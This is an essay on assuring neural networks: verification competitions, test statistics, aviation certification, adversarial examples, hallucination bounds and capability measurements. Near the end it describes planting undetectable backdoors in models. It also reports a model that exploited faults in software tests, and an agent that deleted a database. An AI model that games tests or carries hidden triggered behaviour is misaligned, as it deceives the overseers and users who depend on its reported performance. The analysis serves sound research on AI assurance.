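Researchers compare these programs in a competition each year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

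| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | the aircraft remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | about 4,000 | rewording does not change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | advice is acceptable in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | slight pixel changes do not change the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
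| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | the same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | the same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks are the most favorable case for verification. Each has 300 nodes and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can specify in advance what advice would be unacceptable in a given situation. They also divided the work among 45 networks, each for a different set of circumstances, so the system has meaningful parts that people chose. When researchers first attempted these proofs, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three of the competing programs settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per proof.

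For images, verifiers usually try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given picture stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small, fixed amount. A proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look almost identical. An engineer could not use the proof to predict whether the network will mistake the next husky for a wolf, so VGG-16 can have a perfect score in the table and still misclassify photographs.

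Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers recognised over 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in most of the problems it was given and could not prove any. The problems used only nine pictures, so they don't show how common such failures are.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Kaulen's entry for the competition includes a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66% of the test pictures a verifier could prove that the answer stays correct when pixel values change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8, the figures are 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of the same pictures correctly.

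Verification is further behind for language. The sentence filters in the table are meant to recognise, for example, when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A separate, much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small filter that receives them. The vision transformers have the same basic design as a language model, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make proofs possible. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. However, it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer problems contain almost no false properties that would expose a faulty verifier.

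Verifiers are programs, and they have faults too. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues penalised one established entrant 94 times for wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner once. They hope to eventually require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Why the proofs are hard

The networks in most of these problems use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and have two nodes that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network adds their outputs, and the engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

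The crudest method tracks the range of values through the network. Each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds the total between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It doesn't account for the two nodes never being positive together. A verifier can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second node outputs 0, and if x is below 0, the first node outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in either case, so the property holds.

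Every node whose sign is uncertain may double the number of cases. With 300 such nodes, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far more than anyone could examine. The leading verifiers compute much tighter bounds than simple ranges and split a node into cases only when they have to, which usually keeps the number manageable. They use a heuristic to choose which node to split next, a use that Parnas allows, and a bad choice wastes time without changing the verdict.

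No known method verifies every neural network quickly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network would also be a fast method for a large family of problems that most computer scientists think has none. Edoardo Manino illustrated the connection in a set of competition problems by building logical formulas, each made of many short either-or conditions, into small networks. Finding a counterexample for one of these networks is the same task as finding a way to satisfy all the conditions in its formula at once. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means that they should never approve a false property but may fail to decide about a true one.

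Claims about a network are harder to verify when its input is text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers claims about every text up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that can only submit texts and observe the outputs may have to try them all, because any text it skips could be the exception. The paper recommends proving claims about sets of texts that a formal rule describes, so that the verifier can handle many texts together. This might work for commands in a fixed format, but not for whatever people type into a chatbot.

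A verifier can work through a network one layer at a time, using the range of possible outputs from one layer as the input to the next, so networks are compositional in a mathematical sense. But the ranges mean nothing to an engineer, and a proof about one layer does not give her a component she can use elsewhere. Boiten's claim that networks lack meaningful parts therefore still holds. His claim that testing is the only way to check them is nearly true for large language models but false for a collision-avoidance network with 300 nodes.

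### Repairing one error

Boiten argues that engineers cannot confine a repair to one place, because retraining adjusts weights that contribute to many other results. Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case. He overstates the problem when he adds that regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken, is impossible. A developer can keep every old test and run them all on the retrained network. But she has no reason to believe that errors will appear only in certain places, so if the network passes, she learns little about inputs the tests don't cover.

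In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried a more local repair. They looked for the layers of a language model that mattered most when it recalled a fact, then altered weights in one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered differently worded questions consistently, which seemed to show that the fact was stored in a particular place. The following year Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers such methods identified were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit, so an engineer can sometimes change an answer without having found the part responsible for it.

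### Conventional software that nobody understands

Defenders of neural networks can reply that nobody fully understands large conventional programs either. Boiten partly agrees, saying that formal methods have had limited success with security and resource use, which depend on how a whole system behaves. Bensalem and colleagues note that traditional verification is already difficult for programs of several thousand lines, and most products are far longer. The Ariane 5 failure showed that a component that worked in one system can be dangerous in another.

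Parnas replied in the same 2019 exchange of letters that developers of safety-critical products must "know exactly what their product will do in all possible circumstances", and added that such knowledge is rare because systems are complex and badly structured. He considers this lack of knowledge a fault in conventional software and no excuse for neural networks. He wrote in his 2018 slides that he was concerned about AI making software "even less trustworthy" than it already is.

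This is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it would also rule out much of the software that hospitals and airlines now use. A hospital choosing between a network and a badly structured program cannot reject the network just because it is opaque. The program's advantage is that somebody can improve it. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that a widely used sorting routine in Java would never crash. They failed because it could crash on certain long lists, but the failed proof led them to the function responsible. They corrected it and proved that the new version was free of the fault. Programmers had relied on the routine for years without understanding it well enough, but its structure allowed somebody to understand it later. Interpretability researchers hope to do the same for large networks, but so far they have managed it only for very small ones.

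The verification competition also provides evidence against some of the critics' other claims. In 2017 Parnas wrote that neural networks "can perform simple tasks" but can do nothing that conventional computers cannot. The second claim is trivially true because networks run on conventional computers, but "simple tasks" is no longer a fair description. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and incurred no penalties. Saba had argued that nobody could ever automate the writing of programs, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Human programmers face the same problem, and they manage by setting time limits and writing programs simple enough to analyse.

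Vibecheck is conventional software, although a neural network wrote it. A programmer can read its functions, test them separately and replace them. Boiten's argument is a reason for engineers to keep a large network out of an aircraft's controls, but not to reject a program that such a network has written, once someone has checked the program's parts.

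## Why testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough

Engineers who can't check a network's parts can still test the whole network and count its failures. With a few thousand tests, they can support a claim that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. But the target for the worst failures of an airliner is less than once in a billion hours, and nobody has time to run enough tests to support that claim. The same arithmetic applies to all software, including programs that people wrote and understood line by line.

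### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and each test is a fresh random draw from those uses. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with failure probability p would manage it with probability at most 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

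n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure, p, is below 0.1 takes 29 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes 2,995. For small p, the number of tests needed is very close to 3/p. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to about 4.6, which adds far fewer tests than making p ten times smaller. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4,700 tests to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

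A 95% confidence level means that a system exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty. It is not the chance that the system is safe enough. If a company independently tests twenty versions exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the airliner target comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per ten million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence again takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. That is three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running day and night would need more than three centuries.

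Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers of a system that just met this target should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

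They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment's data, removing faults had reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the common faults first, which leaves the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

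The other way is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Testers would need the same impossible number of hours as before to show that joint failures are rare enough.

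Systems that make few decisions are an exception. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years assumes ten inputs a second, a rate that flight controls may reach. If a system handled one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. Few flight computers handle so few inputs, but a neural network that reads a few dozen scans a day in a hospital can read many thousands in a test. The main difficulty is then finding doctors who can establish the right answer for each scan.

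### How aircraft software gets approved

Airliners fly with software that has had fewer than three billion hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that confidence in this software comes first from understanding its design, and that testing adds to this confidence. Engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, write requirements that rule them out, and check that the specifications and code meet those requirements. The aviation standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives of this kind for the most critical software, compared with 26 for Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects.

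None of those objectives measures a failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that meeting them makes people more confident that the software has no serious faults at all. Software without faults doesn't fail, however long it runs. If P is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is its chance of failing on any one flight if it isn't, the chance of n clean flights is

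P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. A regulator who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can therefore be at least 99% sure that it will never fail. Passengers will want further assurance in case the regulator is wrong. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gives the example of software that is 90% likely to be fault-free but would otherwise fail on one flight in a hundred. Few people would accept that risk, and a modest amount of testing would expose the faults if there were any.

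To see how much the starting belief matters, suppose two engineers have each watched a system run for n hours without a failure and want to know the chance of another 10n failure-free hours. The first knows nothing else about the system, so she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. Littlewood and Strigini show that her chance of seeing t more hours without a failure is n/(n + t). That is 50% for another n hours and 1/11, or about 9%, for another 10n.

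The second engineer has studied the design and was 95% sure beforehand that it had no faults. She can't say how often the system would fail if it did have some, so she assumes whatever would be worst. Let x be the chance that a faulty system gets through n hours. By Bayes' rule, her chance of another 10n clean hours is

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).

If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already. If x is close to 1, the faults are so rare that they will probably stay hidden for another 10n hours. The worst case is in between, at about x = 0.78, where the formula gives 96.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs. The row for the uniform prior gives exact predictions, and the other rows give minimums.

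| Belief before the test | Another n clean hours | Another 10n clean hours | Any period, however long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior over the failure rate | 50% | 9% | falls towards 0 |
| 10% sure of no faults | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% sure of no faults | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% sure of no faults | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% sure of no faults | 99% | 96% | 95% |

Both engineers saw the same clean run, and nearly all the difference between 9% and 96% comes from what they believed beforehand. The second engineer could have given a figure of 95% without running the system at all. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. If testers can run it for only a thousand hours, a clean test will satisfy them only if they already believed it had close to an even chance of lasting the million.

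### Earning the prior

The people who worked out the theory are among those who doubt that aviation's 95% figure is justified. One way to justify such a figure is by a development method's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts out knowing nothing about a method, and then sees it succeed on all n of its previous products, should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes out of 18, and each product needs a long service life before it counts as a success. They complained that aviation authorities set a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted evidence of good practice that fell far short of demonstrating it.

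Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their earlier message still valid. In twenty years of building critical software, industry had collected little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. Rushby and colleagues later proposed asking certifiers how many of a hundred systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail for a related reason. So the 95% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The US regulator's current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still describes its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement. The strongest evidence for the approach is the aircraft's safety record, which accumulated after they were approved.

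Bloomfield and Rushby say that neural networks can't currently earn such a prior because engineers can't study their design in the same way. A network's maker is much closer to the first engineer than to the second. Many networks are in a worse position, because their makers already know that they make mistakes. An image classifier that gets 95% of its test pictures right is certainly not fault-free, and no further study of its design will change that.

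This objection is too broad. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would break a safety requirement, so a network that misjudges a tumour's size could still meet a requirement never to miss one. The prior also doesn't have to be about perfection, since good reasons to think the failure rate is extremely small would do almost as well. One such reason is a proof that a 300-node collision-avoidance network gives acceptable advice in every stated situation. There is nothing comparable for a large language model. Defending the model by arguing that aviation's prior is partly guesswork weakens the case for aircraft software without supplying a prior for the model.

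### Conditions on the tests

All these formulas assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose one photograph in fifty shows snow, and a classifier fails on half of those and on no others, so its true failure probability is 1%. A tester who collects 2,995 photographs in summer may see no failures and claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.1%. More summer photographs would make the tester more confident of a figure that is ten times too low. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), engineers often inherit test cases whose distribution doesn't match the conditions of use.

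The tests must also be independent. Three thousand frames from a camera may show just two minutes of the same street. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor has to allow for such dependence. If the other evidence is weak and the assessor reasons as cautiously as it permits, confidence in the system can fall as it passes more tests, because a mediocre system could also pass a long run of tests if they were nearly identical.

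Testers also have to report how many tests they ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero failure rates that AI developers have published. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and a 0% reported without the number of tests might even be a small rate rounded down. Thirty independent tests without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

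Extrapolation also assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. Weather and fashions change slowly enough for engineers to notice, but people who want a system to fail can change its inputs overnight. A prompt that appears once in a billion ordinary requests can become common the day after somebody posts it online.

Finally, the system must stay the same after testing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, so confidence in a repaired program has to come from another long run without failures. AI companies often retrain their models and change the instructions, tools and permissions around them. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that each piece of test evidence should name the exact configuration it came from and carry an expiry date, and that any change should cancel the evidence that depends on the changed part.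 Nobody has yet shown that the scheme improves decisions, but its premise that test results apply only to the version tested is hard to dispute.

### Uses that need far less

One objection is that hardly any system needs to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini quote draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, under which assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Reactor designers had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Littlewood and Strigini also denied in 2011 that they had ever set a numerical limit on what testing can show. How much testers can show depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests affordable. The remaining doubt is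 whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

This reply is correct, and it shows that testing can sometimes justify using a network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that getting a valid random sample takes a lot of work, even when the target is one failure in a thousand. That work is still feasible for a tool that sorts letters or suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

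Researchers have also found ways to learn more from each test. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study when a developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. Their method builds on one for estimating unseen species. If a naturalist's last thousand sightings include ten species seen only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 1%. Ordinary error bounds are invalid if a developer keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Li and colleagues derive a bound that holds whenever the developer stops, and on records of real coding sessions with AI agents it was tighter than the standard alternatives they tried. The bound covers only kinds of failure nobody has seen. An agent that deletes a database in one session out of a hundred could satisfy it, because the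 developer already knows about that failure and is expected to have dealt with it. The method also needs inputs from real use, or from a source that differs from real use in a known way.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures too rare to show up in testing. The method estimates the probability that each test query would produce bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extend the trend. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as had been tested. This is useful for finding dangers before release, but it is weaker evidence that a system is safe, because it depends on the trend continuing. Butler and Finelli had warned against trusting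 a pattern from moderately reliable systems beyond the range where anyone can test it.

### Letting the first users supply the evidence

An aircraft type can be approved in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping, so manufacturers don't need to know on the first day that it will be safe for its whole life. A fleet may fly a billion hours in total but only 100,000 in its first year. With a prior confidence of 95%, 10,000 hours of testing without failures are enough to predict a first year without failures. That year's record then supports a prediction for the larger fleet flying the next year.

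The engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies on tests and experience alone. The problem is that under a uniform prior, which assumes no other grounds for confidence, an operator who wants a 95% chance of no failures in the next period can add only one nineteenth, or about 5%, to the hours already flown. Koopman accepts the method when a justified prior supports it. Even then, the estimated risk per hour is highest for the earliest passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this fair if that initial risk is already tolerable. They also note that airlines must report incidents and that regulators can ground a fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

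Popular AI services collect experience far faster than any airline. A chatbot that answered a billion requests a day would handle three billion real requests in three days. But this is good evidence only if the answers are checked well, and most users either don't recognise a wrong answer or don't report it. A new version can also reach every user at once, whereas a new aircraft enters service in small numbers. If the version has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million requests, about a thousand people will encounter it on the first day. The company can instead release the version to a small group first, but it must then keep that version in use long enough to see the results.

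## Errors that remain as neural networks improve

A network can score well on average and still do badly on the inputs that matter most. In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find surface defects in pictures of electrical parts. It classified 97.4% of the 1,004 test pictures correctly. But only 110 of the pictures showed a defect, so a program that passed every part would have scored 89%. The network missed 19 of those 110.

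More training might well reduce the 19. Defenders of neural networks have a harder time answering errors that could remain even after a large rise in average accuracy. Somebody may alter an input so that the network gets it wrong, a language model may make up a fact, or a dishonest supplier may have hidden unwanted behaviour in a network before selling it.

### Small changes that reverse an answer

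Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a wrong label of their choice. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but an approximate search succeeded on every picture they tried. For the image classifier that set off the neural network boom in 2012, the average change was less than two steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The altered pictures looked unchanged to a person, but in one set of examples the network labelled them all "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

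Random changes rarely have this effect. In a test on handwritten digits, networks still classified about half the pictures correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Changes designed to cause errors, with about a sixteenth of the strength, made the networks misclassify every picture. Ordinary testing would therefore miss most adversarial examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which only compare weighted sums, are vulnerable to adversarial examples too. Suppose a classifier adds up 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.005 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. A critic who rejects neural networks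 because of adversarial examples should also reject much simpler statistical methods that take many inputs.

More than a decade of work on defences has not solved the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves the claim in its title, and convolutional networks were the standard design for images for most of that time. A theorem about most networks may not hold for a particular trained one. But training a network to resist small changes usually makes it less accurate, as it did for the entries in the 2026 verification competition.

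Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that people often ask for the wrong guarantee. Most research asks whether any harmful change exists within a given distance of an input. Zhao prefers to ask how likely one is:

robustness at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x),

where x′ is a random variation of x within that distance. For a system that nobody is attacking, he considers it enough to keep the proportion of harmful variations below an acceptable threshold, which need not be zero.

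This standard is sensible for a hospital scanner if the hospital controls who can touch the images. A network can still fail it, since random stray laser points made Baidu's obstacle detector miss obstacles. The standard suits cars less well, because a car maker cannot assume that nobody will tamper with road signs. In Communications of the ACM, Ted Lewis and Peter Denning recalled a network that read a clean image of a stop sign correctly, then called it a speed limit sign when a few pixels changed. That demonstration altered only the image, not the sign itself.

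### Fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors are unavoidable at one stage of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often they occur. The proof starts from the estimate that naturalists use for unseen species. If a fifth of the facts of some kind in the training text appear there only once, about a fifth of such facts in future text will be new to the model.

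The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated language model gives statements probabilities that match how often they occur in real text, so it must assign about a fifth of its probability to facts that were not in its training text. It can't distinguish true unfamiliar statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it wouldn't be calibrated, because it would give no probability to anything new.

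In its simplest form the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. It holds for at least 99% of the training sets that chance might produce. With 100 million documents, a fifth of the facts seen once and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time when it generates statements of this kind.

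Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. They also assume that the model writes without a prompt and that, on average, every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. Most importantly, the theorem covers only arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from a rule, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic. It doesn't explain invented references to books and articles either, since real ones usually appear many times in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions no longer guarantees anything once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

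The simple formula gives no useful bound even for birthdays. Each true birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues fixed this in 2025 with a theorem that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". Under this theorem, if a fifth of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong.

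A model that is allowed to decline to answer can avoid the lower bound on errors by giving up calibration. The first stage of training, learning to predict text, tends to make a model calibrated, because if its likelier statements had too little probability overall, raising them all together would reduce the training error. Since people who write down a birthday usually know it, a model that imitates their writing will seldom say "I don't know". Developers can then train it further to say so whenever it is unsure. Its answers no longer match the pattern of the text, so the miscalibration term grows and the lower bound can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". They conclude that hallucinations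 are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have been through the first stage alone.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the hallucinations that persist after the later stages of training to grading. Nine of ten widely used tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. The paper proposes tests that state a confidence threshold and penalise mistakes to match. With a threshold of 90% and a penalty of nine points, a model that is right with probability p expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. This would help, but three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which is free to train its models for something other than scores on public tests.

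A model also needs a reliable way to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that signals inside language models help to predict whether an answer is correct. Confidence scores were less useful for Dong and colleagues' defect detector. Rejecting outputs with less than 95% confidence caught two of the 19 missed defects. Their own method, which compares two maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer, caught ten but also flagged 64 good parts. A more sensitive version caught 17 but flagged 468 good parts, more than half of the total. A factory could use that version only if it had people to inspect the rejected parts.

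Other false answers disappear when the model improves. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably gave the correct answer, one.

### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The company could hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to change the network's answer by slightly changing the input. It could then charge applicants to tell them which digits of the requested amount to change. The bank might test the network on thousands of past applications and find nothing wrong.

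Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that any classifier can be given such a backdoor, and that an inspector who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption banks and websites already rely on.

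They also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single layer of nodes between input and output. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell whether those models contain a backdoor. They assumed that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones. The stronger result doesn't cover today's large language models.

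An efficient test for adversarial examples may be unable to distinguish a network that resists every small change to its inputs from one for which every input has a small change that causes an error. This doesn't contradict the proofs of robustness that verifiers have produced for small networks, because "efficient" describes how the work grows with the size of the network, and a verifier may take an impractically long time on a large one.

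Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the rule that sets off a network's hidden behaviour if the attacker could influence the network only through the labels of its training examples. The defender needs the network's weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. But a bank that suspects nothing has no such examples, and the theorem does not address how to discover that a backdoor exists.

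Conventional software has a similar weakness. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that nobody could find it by reading the source code. Programmers kept using compilers, but they had to care about where theirs came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest comparable precautions for networks, such as making the supplier prove that it trained the network correctly. They admit that this is much harder when the bank is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers. Their theorem gives the bank good reason to distrust a supplier's network, but much less reason to distrust one that its own staff trained.

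### Whether reliability is rising

Boiten predicted that further training would bring "no foundational increase in reliability". Marcus had made a similar point in Nautilus in 2022, citing Google research in which larger models of the GPT-3 type were more fluent but no more trustworthy. The figures people most often use to test such claims come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. METR gets both from a curve fitted to the results, which can be written as

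probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert takes, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). By May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. The 80% horizon grew about sevenfold in less than a year, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its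 set of tasks in between. If the curves are right, the chance of failing a 25-minute task fell from 20% to about 4%.

If Boiten meant that networks would not fail less often, he was wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. He could still reply that this improvement is not "foundational". For both GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is between a fifth and a sixth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so b has hardly changed. One sign of a more basic improvement would be a model that succeeded almost every time up to some length and failed only beyond it. The published figures instead show success declining as gradually as before, but starting from longer tasks. If no fall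 in the failure rate would count as foundational, though, Boiten's claim is about assurance, and measuring performance cannot test it.

The most recent measurements are less certain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests so often that its 50% horizon could be 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers count those attempts. METR (2026) found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

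Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise in the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to over 3 hours was almost entirely in the harder range, which makes it more impressive.

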